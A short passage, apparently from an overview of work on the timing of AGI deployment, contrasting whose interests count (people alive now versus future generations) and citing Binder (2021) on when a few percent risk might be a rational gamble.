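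The dates depend heavily on whose interests he counts. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In 2003 he had shown that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. A selfish developer and a government concerned with future generations could therefore agree on how fast alignment was progressing but choose very different release dates.
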